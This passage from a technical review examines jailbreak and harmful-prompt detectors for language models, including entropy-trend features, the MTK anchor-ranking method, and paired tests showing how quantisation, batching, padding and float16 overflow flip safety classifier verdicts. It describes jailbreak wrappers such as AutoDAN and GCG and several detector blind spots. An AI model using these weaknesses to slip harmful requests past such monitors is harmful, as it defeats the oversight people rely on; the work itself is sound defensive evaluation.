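The team concludes that how entropy changes along the prompt is a more reliable signal than its overall level. The last two rows support this for Llama and Gemma, but on Qwen3 mean entropy did better than τ. The choice of layer also matters. At the last layer the team read, mean entropy averaged 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen3 over the six pairs, well above τ at its chosen layer.

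The results for τ also varied considerably around their averages. On Qwen3, τ reached 0.901 when the test paired WildJailbreak with AdvBench, but only 0.541, close to chance, when it paired UltraChat with StrongREJECT.

Although the paper's title mentions jailbreaks, its three harmful benchmarks consist of direct harmful requests, without the role-play or added text that attackers use to get past a model's refusals. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, which have had no safety training, and the team did not check whether any model would comply. The study therefore tests whether entropy trends can identify harmful requests, but does not test whether they still can when someone disguises the request.

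### When harmless prompts resemble harmful ones

The team repeated the test with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in topic and wording. For one of these, "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste," τ on Llama was −0.667, a steep fall of the kind the detector classifies as harmful. Over the three harmful benchmarks, the AUROC of τ dropped to 0.351 on Llama, 0.417 on Qwen3 and 0.320 on Gemma.

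Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the two classes and call it a diagnostic rather than a failure, since most prompts in ordinary use are routine requests. But overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.35 means that, given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the detector usually scored the harmless one as more harmful.

Even a small share of such prompts could be a problem at a strict threshold. If 1% of a service's harmless traffic resembled these prompts and the detector flagged 30% of them, they alone would produce an FPR of 0.3%, three times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed in their research comparisons.

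Prompt length may explain much of the reversal. Suppose that entropy falls over the first ten positions of any prompt, as the model picks up the topic, and then fluctuates at a lower level without a trend. A prompt with only ten entropies would have a τ of −1. In a prompt with 100 entropies, the early fall would account for 945 of the 4,950 pairs and the remaining pairs would roughly cancel, giving a τ of about −0.19. A detector that treats falling entropy as a sign of harm would then flag short prompts whatever they asked for. (Gemma's harmful direction is upward, but the same argument works with the sign reversed.)

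Most AdvBench requests are a single sentence, as are the harmless JailbreakBench prompts that the team quotes. If the UltraChat and WildJailbreak prompts are longer on average, length would help the detector in the main test but not with JailbreakBench. This is a guess, because the team left comparisons with length and perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text) to future work. Length is easy to check, and *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did so for a different detector. On that paper's data, a classifier given only the length of each prompt had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.62.

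### Testing the claim that scale invariance brings robustness

Nikolenko and colleagues write that τ and ρ are "scale-invariant and thus more robust". Both are scale-invariant with respect to the entropies. The paper's main evidence for greater robustness is that τ's average AUROC was similar on all three models, with a standard deviation of 0.021.

That is a different question from whether a verdict stays the same when the scale changes. The three models differ in their training, their tokenisers and the direction that signals harm, and two detectors can have the same AUROC but classify many prompts differently. A direct test would keep the model and the prompts fixed, vary only the scale and count how many verdicts change. The next section explains how to design one.

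Scale can also affect the entropies themselves, before they are ranked. In the formula above, multiplying every hidden state by c multiplies every logit by c, which is the same as dividing the temperature by c. The previous section showed that a 3% change in temperature can reverse the order of two entropies. Logit-lens software often normalises the hidden state before applying W_U, which cancels a common factor. The published formula does not include this step, so if a developer implements it literally, the detector's ranks can change when the activations grow.

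Fine-tuning can be even more damaging if it reverses the direction that signals harm. If the direction reversed completely and the detector kept using the old one, its AUROC would fall from 0.798 to 0.202. The team acknowledges that the direction may need to be re-estimated periodically.

A change of tokenisation can alter τ even if the entropies at all other positions stay the same. Suppose that a new tokenisation splits the second token of the five-token example in two. The second half of a word is usually easy to guess once the model has read the first, so the new position might have an entropy of 1. The entropies become 6, 1, 3, 4 and 2.5. Six of the ten pairs now fall and four rise, so τ goes from −0.67 to −0.2. In practice, the other entropies would probably change too. The team lists tokenisation and prompt length among the factors that affect these entropies, and τ is not invariant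 to changes in either.

### Manifold trajectory kinetics

A jailbreak often consists of a harmful request inside a wrapper, the added text that persuades the model to comply. The model might therefore process it partly like a harmful request and partly like a harmless one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, looked for this mix in prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to write readable jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to lie closer to known harmful requests in roughly layers 16 to 20, then drifted towards harmless ones after about layer 22.

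Manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK) tracks a prompt through all of a model's layers and looks for unusual paths. It needs a reference set of labelled prompts, called anchors. The default set has 800 harmless anchors and 800 harmful ones, none of them jailbreaks. The harmless anchors are 300 prompts each from Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction datasets, and 200 from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The harmful anchors are direct requests from three public datasets.

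At every layer, MTK takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token and measures its distance to the corresponding hidden state of each anchor. The default is Euclidean distance, which worked slightly better than cosine distance in the team's tests. MTK sorts all 1,600 anchors from nearest to farthest and finds the k nearest harmless ones, with k = 10 by default. Its feature for that layer is the average position of those k anchors in the full list:

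r = (1/k) Σ (j + m_j), for j = 1 to k

Here m_j is the number of harmful anchors that are closer to the prompt than the j-th nearest harmless anchor. Suppose k is 3 and the three nearest harmless anchors have 0, 1 and 4 harmful anchors ahead of them. The harmless anchors are then in positions 1, 3 and 7 of the list, so r = 11/3, or about 3.67. With no harmful anchors ahead, r would be 2. At the default settings, r ranges from 5.5, when the ten nearest anchors are all harmless, to 805.5, when every harmful anchor is nearer than any harmless one.

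A model with 32 layers thus turns each prompt into a list of 32 average ranks. To decide which lists are unusual, MTK uses an Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers. Each tree in the forest takes a random sample of harmless examples, picks a layer at random, and splits the sample at a random value between the smallest and the largest rank at that layer. It then splits each part again in the same way. An unusual list ends up alone after only a few splits, while a typical one needs many. The forest averages the number of splits h over all its trees and converts it into a score:

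s = 2^(−h/c)

The team used 500 trees with samples of up to 512 examples. The constant c is the average number of splits for a sample of that size, about 11.6. A prompt isolated after 4 splits on average would score 0.79, while one that needed 11.6 would score 0.5. To allow an FPR of 5%, the developer sets the threshold at the score that 5% of harmless prompts exceed.

The forest trains on the harmless anchors, and each anchor is at distance zero from itself. It is easy to forget to leave an anchor out when ranking its own neighbours, and the training examples will then look closer to harmless prompts than a new harmless prompt can.

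MTK's ranks don't change when an update rescales all of a layer's hidden states by the same factor, as long as the developer recomputes the anchors with the updated model. This follows from the previous section's general result about distances. The factor can differ between layers because MTK never compares distances across layers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that neighbourhoods are more stable than raw activations when the model changes. But they tested each model with anchors processed by that same model, so their results show that the method works on several models, not that a fitted detector still works after the model changes. Anyone who wants to test this can start from the official code, Rookie143's *MTK*, which includes the anchor prompts and a separate script for each of the four language models.

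### How well MTK separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts

The team tested MTK on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B with ten kinds of jailbreak that were not designed to evade the detector. Each test used 500 jailbreaks and 500 harmless prompts. MTK's AUROC, averaged over the ten attacks, ranged from 0.923 on Vicuna to 0.953 on Mistral. The best competitor overall was SelfDefend, which uses GPT-3.5 to judge the prompt; its averages ranged from 0.837 to 0.855. MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. Its worst result was 0.835, for an attack on Vicuna that combines a hand-written template with random search. A classifier applied directly to the last layer's activations reached 0.976 on the same attack.

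These are the developers' own figures. The section on reference sets covers an independent re-evaluation, and the section on deliberate adversaries covers attackers who know how MTK works.

The results are weaker at strict thresholds. The table shows the TPR for GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. The table also includes HiddenDetect for comparison, which measures how closely the model's hidden states match a direction associated with refusal.

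| FPR allowed | MTK | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% |
| 10% | 95% | 88% |

MTK outperforms HiddenDetect throughout, but MTK still misses four in five jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is about what a public service needs. That miss rate is imprecise because the test used only 500 harmless prompts, so a single false positive is already a rate of 0.2%.

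The choice of anchors had a large effect. With harmful anchors from a single dataset, SafeRLHF, the AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.929 when the harmless anchors came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat. Reducing both sets of anchors from 800 to 200 lowered the average AUROC over three attacks from 0.938 to 0.838, while doubling them to 1,600 gave 0.906. The outlier method mattered about as much. Replacing the Isolation Forest with a one-class support vector machine gave 0.878 on the same three attacks, and a method based on principal components gave 0.814. Ranks are relative to a particular set of anchors, so a detector that is protected against rescaling can still be harmed by a poor choice of anchors.

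The team also adapted MTK to two models that accept images, using 300 harmless and 300 harmful text-image pairs as anchors. MTK averaged 0.940 on LLaVA and 0.924 on Qwen-VL across three collections of multimodal jailbreaks. HiddenDetect averaged 0.928 on LLaVA and 0.878 on Qwen-VL.

### Harmless prompts with alarming keywords

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK separately on pseudo-malicious prompts, which are harmless questions that a crude filter might block, such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" They set each detector's threshold to allow a 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts from Dolly, then measured how often it flagged harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The comparison below includes SmoothLLM, which makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and checks how the model responds to each.

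| Detector | TPR on GCG jailbreaks | FPR on ordinary prompts | FPR on prompts with alarming keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |

MTK did very well here, though oddly it flagged the alarming prompts less often than the ordinary ones. The likely reason is that 200 of its harmless anchors also came from OR-Bench, so a test prompt from that benchmark would usually be close to similar harmless prompts. The paper's appendix shows that OR-Bench supplied both anchors and test prompts, although the team writes that the two came from different datasets. AdvBench was also used for both, as a source of harmful anchors and as the source of the requests that the team turned into jailbreaks.

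The team added OR-Bench prompts to the other detectors' training data to check whether the extra examples explained MTK's advantage. SelfDefend's FPR on the alarming prompts fell from 55% to 26% with no loss of TPR. SmoothLLM's fell from 4% to 2%, but its TPR also fell, from 95% to 81%. So MTK seems to make better use of such examples than the other detectors. It remains unclear how MTK would treat alarming but harmless prompts from a source it had never seen.

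The team also removed every OR-Bench prompt that the model itself refused, arguing that no detector reading the model's internal state could recognise such a prompt as harmless. This is reasonable for isolating the detector's own errors, but the removed prompts are probably the hardest ones, and the users who wrote them would still get a refusal.

The competitors' figures depend heavily on the test. A TPR of 95% at an FPR of 6% implies an AUROC of at least 0.89, since the TPR cannot fall as the threshold loosens. In the main comparison, however, SmoothLLM's AUROC against GCG on Llama 2 was 0.551. The two tests used different harmless prompts, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a gap that large is a reason not to give much weight to MTK's exact lead over any one competitor.

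### Relative and raw features on the same data

MTK's results can't show whether ranks are better than distances, because Zhang and colleagues did not test an otherwise identical version that used distances. They concede that using only ranks to measure closeness "may not be optimal". Two other experiments come closer to a direct comparison.

Luo and colleagues built a detector from attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. A model computes these weights separately in many units called heads. The team inserted three learned vectors, which they call a probe, near the start of the prompt and measured each head's attention from the prompt's final token to these vectors. A set of decision trees then turned these measurements into a harmfulness score. One problem is that attention is shared among all the tokens, so a longer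 prompt can leave less for the probe whatever its content.

To cancel this effect, the team tried a relative feature, which compares attention to the probe with attention to a matched control at the same head:

r = ln((A_probe + ε) / (A_control + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If a head gives the probe a weight of 0.02 and the control 0.01, r is about ln 2, or 0.69. If a longer prompt halves both weights, the probe's raw weight drops to 0.01 but r hardly changes. "Relative" here means a log ratio, much like the gene ratios in the previous section, not a rank.

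The team trained on BeaverTails and tested on WildJailbreak. The relative feature had an AUROC of 0.744, the raw feature 0.803, and the two together 0.816. This is a poor result for the relative feature, which was meant to withstand changes of dataset. The relative feature probably removed some information about harm along with the effect of length. This was a single side experiment with no reported margin of error, so the small gain from combining the features may be noise.

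A pure comparison would have kept only the sign of r. It might still work better on new data, as coarse features sometimes do, but the team did not test this.

In the appendix of the entropy study, Nikolenko and colleagues also compared τ with the slope of a straight line fitted to the entropies, which captures the same trend but also how steep it is. Over the six pairs of datasets, the slope had a higher AUROC than τ on Llama (0.838 against 0.798) and Qwen3 (0.931 against 0.752), but a lower one on Gemma (0.772 against 0.796). These figures may overstate the slope's advantage. No AUROC in the appendix's tables for individual layers falls below 0.5, although the main text gives 0.458 for τ at Gemma's final layer. The team may have chosen each feature's direction after seeing the labels when they made those tables, which would inflate the AUROC of any feature whose direction varies between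 datasets.

The monotone fraction, which counts steps regardless of their size, beat the slope on Llama and Qwen3, scoring 0.941 on both. This is not clear evidence for discarding magnitudes, because the paper defines the feature in two ways. The main text gives the count used above, while the appendix describes upward changes "relative to total variation", which suggests adding up the sizes of the changes. In the five-token example, the entropy falls by 3, rises by 1 and falls by 1.5. The falls make up two of the three steps, or 0.67, but 4.5 of the 5.5 nats of total movement, or 0.82. Rescaling all the entropies by the same factor changes neither version, but only the count is unchanged under every increasing function, so a developer should check which version the released code computes before relying on that invariance.

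## Designing a paired test, with numerical precision as the worked case

A paired test runs a classifier on the same examples before and after a change and counts the verdicts that differ. It is the most direct check on a claim of invariance. The procedure is short:

1. State the transformation exactly. "Lower precision" is too vague for anyone to repeat, but "bfloat16 instead of float32, on the same GPU, with the same batch size and padding" is specific enough.
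2. Confirm that the transformation preserves the correct label. A change of number format does, since the text stays the same. For a change of wording, people have to read a sample of the pairs.
3. Run the unchanged version twice. Any verdicts that differ between these two runs form a noise floor for the comparison.
4. Run the same examples through the changed version with the same threshold.
5. Count the changed verdicts separately for harmful and harmless examples, and in each direction.

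Language models often return different outputs for the same input, but testers easily skip the repeat run because they assume that computers are deterministic. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, measures its noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders.

The method comes from metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know a program's correct output. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that the program returns the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to language models in a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests edit the input in a way that should not change the prediction, and the model fails if the prediction changes. When the team swapped place names in tweets about airlines, Google's commercial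 sentiment classifier failed 20.8% of the tests.

CheckList also has directional tests, which check that a prediction moves in a known direction or does not move in the wrong one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. A safety team needs both invariance and directional tests, since a classifier can be invariant without being accurate. A directional test could add a harmful request to a harmless document and check that the score does not fall. Neither kind of test requires labelled data, but without labels a tester can't tell whether a changed verdict is better or worse.

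*MTTM* (2023) applies metamorphic testing to text moderation software, using 11 kinds of edit drawn from a study of 2,000 real messages. Up to 83.9% of the generated test cases exposed an error in Google's filter, and up to 82.5% in Huawei's. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) does the same for audio with 14 kinds of edit and reports error rates of up to 51.1% for commercial products. These are the highest rates for each product, and the edits were meant to get toxic content past a filter, so incidental changes probably cause far fewer errors. Both studies edited only toxic content, so they can reveal new misses but not new false alarms.

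### Why accuracy can miss changed verdicts

Suppose that a test covers 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and a software update changes these verdicts:

| | Flagged before, not after | Flagged after, not before |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 26 | 4 |
| Harmless prompts | 24 | 4 |

Thirty verdicts went from right to wrong (26 new misses and 4 new false alarms), and 28 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 2 in 2,000, or 0.1 percentage points, but 58 verdicts changed, a flip rate of 2.9%. The classifier now flags fewer inputs in both classes. The TPR fell by 2.2 points and the FPR by 2.0, as one would expect if the scores had shrunk and the threshold had stayed in place.

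Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same pattern after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse.

The team attributes the many answers corrected by random damage to models' tendency to be less sure of their wrong answers, which makes those answers easier for a small disturbance to change. On a multiple-choice exam, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the original model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The effects cancel even more easily for a classifier with two possible verdicts, since every wrong verdict that changes becomes right. At 90% accuracy, changing 1% of the right verdicts and 9% of the wrong ones leaves accuracy unchanged.

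Newer models show the same pattern. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, put 31,275 questions to a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list. A 4-bit version gave six fewer right answers than the original: 436 answers changed from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another.

### McNemar's test

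McNemar's test checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. It ignores the pairs that did not change. With b changes in one direction and c in the other:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If every changed pair were equally likely to change in either direction, χ² would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so testers conventionally call values above 3.84 significant.

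In the example above, 30 verdicts got worse and 28 got better, so a test of correctness gives a χ² of 4/58, or 0.07, which is not significant. But 50 of those 58 prompts lost their flag and only 8 gained one, so a test of direction gives a χ² of 30.4, which is highly significant. For a safety classifier, it makes sense to run the test within each class, where it compares new misses with newly caught attacks and new false alarms with removed ones.

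McNemar's test is useful for finding a systematic shift in one direction, but a non-significant result does not prove invariance. If 500 verdicts flip in each direction, χ² is zero even though 1,000 verdicts changed. When few verdicts change, testers replace the formula with an exact calculation. If both directions are equally likely, the probability that five flips all go the same way is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%, so a test with five or fewer flips can never reach significance at the 5% level. A claim of invariance covers every input, so a single flip beyond the noise floor is a counterexample.

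### Equivalence bounds

A team that wants to show that a change is harmless has to say in advance how much change it would accept. It then computes a confidence interval for the effect and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside that bound. For n pairs, an approximate 95% interval for the net change is:

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b counts the changes for the worse and c the changes for the better.

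In the running example, accuracy changed by somewhere between −0.85 and +0.65 points, which satisfies a bound of ±1 point. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) uses the same bound for image models converted to 8-bit integers. The conversions that kept accuracy still flipped 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions. Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure to bound for a safety classifier. The formula gives a change in TPR of between −3.3 and −1.1 points when applied to the 1,000 harmful prompts alone, so the update fails.

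The bound on false alarms should be much tighter. If a service has an FPR of 0.1%, an increase of one percentage point would multiply its false alarms by eleven.

The interval above breaks down when no verdict flips, because its width is then zero. But no flips in a sample does not mean no flips at all. If the true flip rate is p, the probability of seeing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% limit:

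p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After no flips in 1,000 pairs, the flip rate could still be about 0.3%. If all those flips were new false alarms, they would add three times what an FPR of 0.1% allows in total. To show that an update adds no more than 0.01%, a team would need about 30,000 harmless prompts without a flip. Harmless prompts are at least cheap for a public service to collect. (Blagojevich and Sunderland give a limit of 0.15% after no flips in 2,400 pairs, slightly above 3/n, because they use a two-sided interval.)

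The pairs must also be independent. Ten spacing variants of each of 100 prompts make 1,000 pairs, but if the variants of a prompt tend to flip together, they provide little more information than 100 independent pairs would, and the limit is closer to 3%.

### Why batch size and number format change the activations

Servers process several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because sums are rounded, the order can change the result. For example, the bfloat16 format has only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Hardware often keeps running totals in a more precise format, which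 makes such errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

Of the three formats that matter here, float32 is the most precise and uses the most memory. Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but float16 uses three more of them for precision, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. This leaves fewer bits for range, so its largest number is only 65,504, while bfloat16 covers about the same range as float32.

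### The same probe under different arithmetic

Alizishaan Khatri's *Same Probe, Different Numbers* is a paired test of activation probes under these changes. Khatri ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in all three formats. The 768 probes were either linear or small neural networks. Each read activations at one of four depths and one of four positions: the last prompt token or the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token. Khatri trained each one on activations at a batch size of 4 in one format, then applied it unchanged to the others.

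None of the probes detected harm. They classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

At the last prompt token, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 points in 1,392 comparisons. For the probes on the final layer that had learned from float32 activations, Khatri also compared individual verdicts between pairs of runs:

| Token the probe read | Verdicts that flipped | Same generated text | Different generated text | Mean accuracy change (points) |
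|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

The exact figure for the prompt is 0.076%, or about one verdict in 1,300. Changing only the batch size flipped 0.14% of these verdicts in bfloat16, 0.018% in float16 and none in float32, roughly in line with the size of each format's rounding steps.

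The probe's verdict flips much more often during generation because the generated text diverges. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model writes, and everything after that token may differ. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases. By the 20th token, the two runs were on different tokens in 25% of cases. The verdict flipped in about 0.15% of cases where the sampled tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where the text had diverged.

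In this experiment the correct label depended only on the prompt, so it stayed the same even when the generated text changed. If a monitor judges responses instead, a changed verdict may be correct, because one response may be more harmful than the other. To test such a monitor's own stability, a developer can save the text from one run and pass it through the model under both configurations.

At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts flipped from the first class to the second and 6,813 flipped back. McNemar's formula gives a χ² of 1.5, well short of significance, although 13,484 verdicts had changed. (The flips are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but dependence would usually make the evidence for a shift weaker still.)

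Dependence also limits what can be concluded from the study's finding that no verdict flipped in 201,960 float32 evaluations when only the batch size changed. The evaluations reuse 1,870 reviews and messages across different models, probes, positions and batch sizes. Treating each text as the independent unit puts the upper limit on the flip rate at about 0.16%, compared with 0.0015% if every evaluation were independent.

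The prompt results are reassuring for probes that screen inputs, but the tasks were easier than most safety work. A probe that separates spam from ordinary messages with 98% accuracy leaves few examples near its decision boundary. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they must classify harder examples at low false positive rates. The TPR at an FPR of 1% moved by at most 0.34 points in these tests, though with about a thousand test messages per task, that FPR allows at most about ten false positives. Production servers also use batches much larger than 16. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the float32 runs used a different GPU, so differences between float32 and the other formats could come from either the format or the GPU.

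### Nearest neighbours and close comparisons

Rounding affected the probes less than it affected which examples were closest together. Khatri measured overlap by finding each example's ten nearest neighbours in two runs and dividing the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. If one of the ten neighbours is replaced, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. At the prompt, the typical overlap was 0.95 in bfloat16 and 0.99 in float16, and the lowest value in any comparison was 0.70. An average of 0.95 would result if about a quarter of the examples had a single neighbour replaced.

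The overall arrangement of the points hardly changed. The lists differed because many neighbours are almost equally distant, so a small error is enough to reorder them. Smaller neighbourhoods were slightly less stable, with an overlap of 94.2% for five neighbours and 95.9% for fifty.

Rounding can reverse a close comparison between two values. If it can move each value by at most ε, the larger can fall by ε while the smaller rises by ε, so their order is certain to survive only if the gap between them exceeds 2ε. A magnitude rule, which compares one value with a fixed threshold, needs a margin of only ε. The worst case for a comparison may be rare, because an error that moves both values together cancels out.

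*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2ε bound to quantised models. Models that kept their classification accuracy still returned a different top result for 14% to 46% of search queries. Classification training encourages a wide gap between the correct class and the others, but few of the queries had a gap wide enough to guarantee that the top result would stay the same. A nearest-neighbour safety classifier may have the same problem, since it essentially searches for the stored item most similar to its input.

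It may apply less strongly to MTK, which averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless anchors. If two of those anchors swap places, the average does not change. If a harmless anchor swaps places with an adjacent harmful one, the average moves by only 0.1. A detector that relied on the single nearest example would not benefit from this averaging. Neighbour-based detectors still seem likely to be more exposed than linear probes, but Khatri measured neighbour lists rather than the verdicts of a detector that uses them, so a developer of such a detector would have to count the flipped verdicts directly.

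### Overflow in float16

In float16, Gemma 3 4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, and became infinities and then NaN ("not a number"). Khatri excluded this configuration because all the logits and every activation vector recorded at the three deeper layers were unusable.

Such a failure can easily go unnoticed in a safety classifier. In standard floating-point arithmetic, both NaN > x and NaN < x are false for every x, so a rule that flags a prompt when its score exceeds a threshold will never flag a prompt whose score is NaN. Comparison rules have the same problem, since a pair that votes to flag when X_i < X_j does not vote if either value is NaN. Two features that both overflow to infinity become tied, whatever their order was before.

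The classifier should check that every value is finite before it compares anything, and the system should treat a failed check as an error rather than as a verdict of "harmless". Checking only average activations or a few outputs might miss an overflow that occurs only on certain prompts.

### Other requests in the batch

A batch can affect a verdict in ways other than rounding. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers on topics, emotions and sentiment and varied the serving conditions one at a time. Changing the batch shape altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons in float32, but in bfloat16 it moved one example's predicted probabilities by 56.7 points. The team therefore recommends monitoring probabilities rather than labels. This is especially relevant to a classifier with a strict threshold, because a score can cross 0.99 without coming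 near 0.5.

With one common kind of 8-bit arithmetic, the other requests in a batch can change a prompt's label, because the software sets a single scale based on the activations in the whole batch. Suppose the largest activation is 12.7 and the integers run up to 127, so each step is 0.1. If another user's message raises the largest activation to 127, each step becomes 1.0, and values of 2.1 and 2.4 both round to 2. In batches of 256, this changed about 3.7% of the labels from the most sensitive type of classifier. Using a scale fixed in advance removed the effect.

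Padding had the largest effect. Servers pad shorter texts with blank tokens so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. In some of the classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model, padding on the left shifted the position number of every real token, which gave the model a different input. About one label in five changed in comparisons for these classifiers. Two newer models the team tested didn't have this problem. A tester studying batch size should still keep the padded length constant, or the test may measure the effect of padding instead.

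### Quantised models

Quantisation usually changes a model more than a new batch size does. Operators often quantise a model after someone else has validated it, so a paired test is particularly useful for checking the quantised version. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared quantisation with other sources of change on 2,400 questions, using two models from Cloudflare.

| Change | Flips, 9B model | Flips, 27B model |
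|---|---|---|
| Restart llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Switch to another program, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Change batch size from 1 to 8, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| Quantise to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Quantise to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Quantising to 4 bits changed between 3.5% and 5.8% of decisions, clearly more than any other source of change. The 8-bit results depend more on the choice of noise floor. The smallest 8-bit effect on the 9B model was 21 flips in llama.cpp, and the fairer comparison is with a restart in llama.cpp, which changed nothing. The 21 flips look like noise only when compared with the 20 flips from restarting the 4-bit version in vLLM.

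One repeat may not be enough to measure the floor. When the pair started the 4-bit version of the larger model a third time, comparing the three runs two at a time gave 4, 22 and 22 flips. They recommend restarting several times and reporting the largest difference. They also recommend running the original and quantised models in the same program, since the combined effect of changing the program and the format isn't just the sum of the two separate effects.

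Flips were concentrated among uncertain decisions. On the smaller model, questions on which the original's confidence was below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the set but at least 86% of the flips for every quantised version. Some classes were also more fragile than others. In a task that sorts customer requests by intent, the 4-bit versions changed 2.0% to 2.6% of verdicts on requests that fitted none of the listed intents, compared with 0.2% on the rest. Harmful prompts might also be a fragile class, and an average over mostly harmless traffic would not show it. These tests used one family of models on one type of hardware, and none of the tasks was harm detection.

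Comparison rules may offer little protection against quantisation. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained a linear classifier to tell from a model's hidden states whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Its accuracy was almost perfect from the first quantised layer through the middle layers and stayed above 80% in the last third. Scaling all the hidden states to the same length did not reduce its accuracy, so quantisation must change their direction as well as their size. A rule that ignores a common scale factor therefore ignores only part of the change. The rest may still not affect a safety verdict, since it may lie mostly in directions that the safety classifier doesn't use.

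The evidence on probes is mildly encouraging. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), 4-bit quantisation did not affect the AUROC or false positive rate of lie-detecting probes on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.998 for probes that detect false answers in 4-bit models, but does not directly compare these models with their unquantised versions. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) compares quantised models with the originals and finds that true and false statements were easiest to separate in the originals.

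AUROC can't show how many verdicts changed after quantisation. Training a new probe on the quantised model's activations also doesn't test whether a probe trained before quantisation still works. To test that, a developer would freeze the existing probe and its threshold, quantise the model underneath, and count the verdicts that change on harmful and harmless prompts.

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a 4-bit guard model about one-seventh the size of the original, with a better F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) and a lower false positive rate in English and five of eight other languages. The comparison can't isolate the effect of quantisation, because Meta also removed parts of the network and trained the smaller guard to imitate a larger one. That training may well explain the improvement.

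Quantising the model that a guard watches leaves the guard unchanged but alters the responses it classifies. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 labelled safe fell by 3.5 points when the models writing them went from float16 to 4 bits. Using human labels, the researchers estimated that harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points, so many of the new flags were probably correct and should not all be counted as instability. As a control, the researchers generated each set of responses again in shuffled order. For one of the models in float16, 92% of the responses were identical, and the label from a simple keyword detector changed for only one response.

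Since flips tend to occur near the boundary, an operator can run a quantised classifier to save memory and send only the close cases to the original. Kasa and colleagues caught all 44 flips in a held-out test by recomputing the 22% of predictions with the smallest margins. Blagojevich and Sunderland reached 99.5% to 99.7% agreement with the original by escalating 17% to 18% of public questions, but on their own company's data they had to escalate 26% to 30%. For a safety classifier, the relevant margin is the distance from the threshold it actually uses, which may be far from the point where the two classes are equally likely.

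## Testing changes of tokenisation

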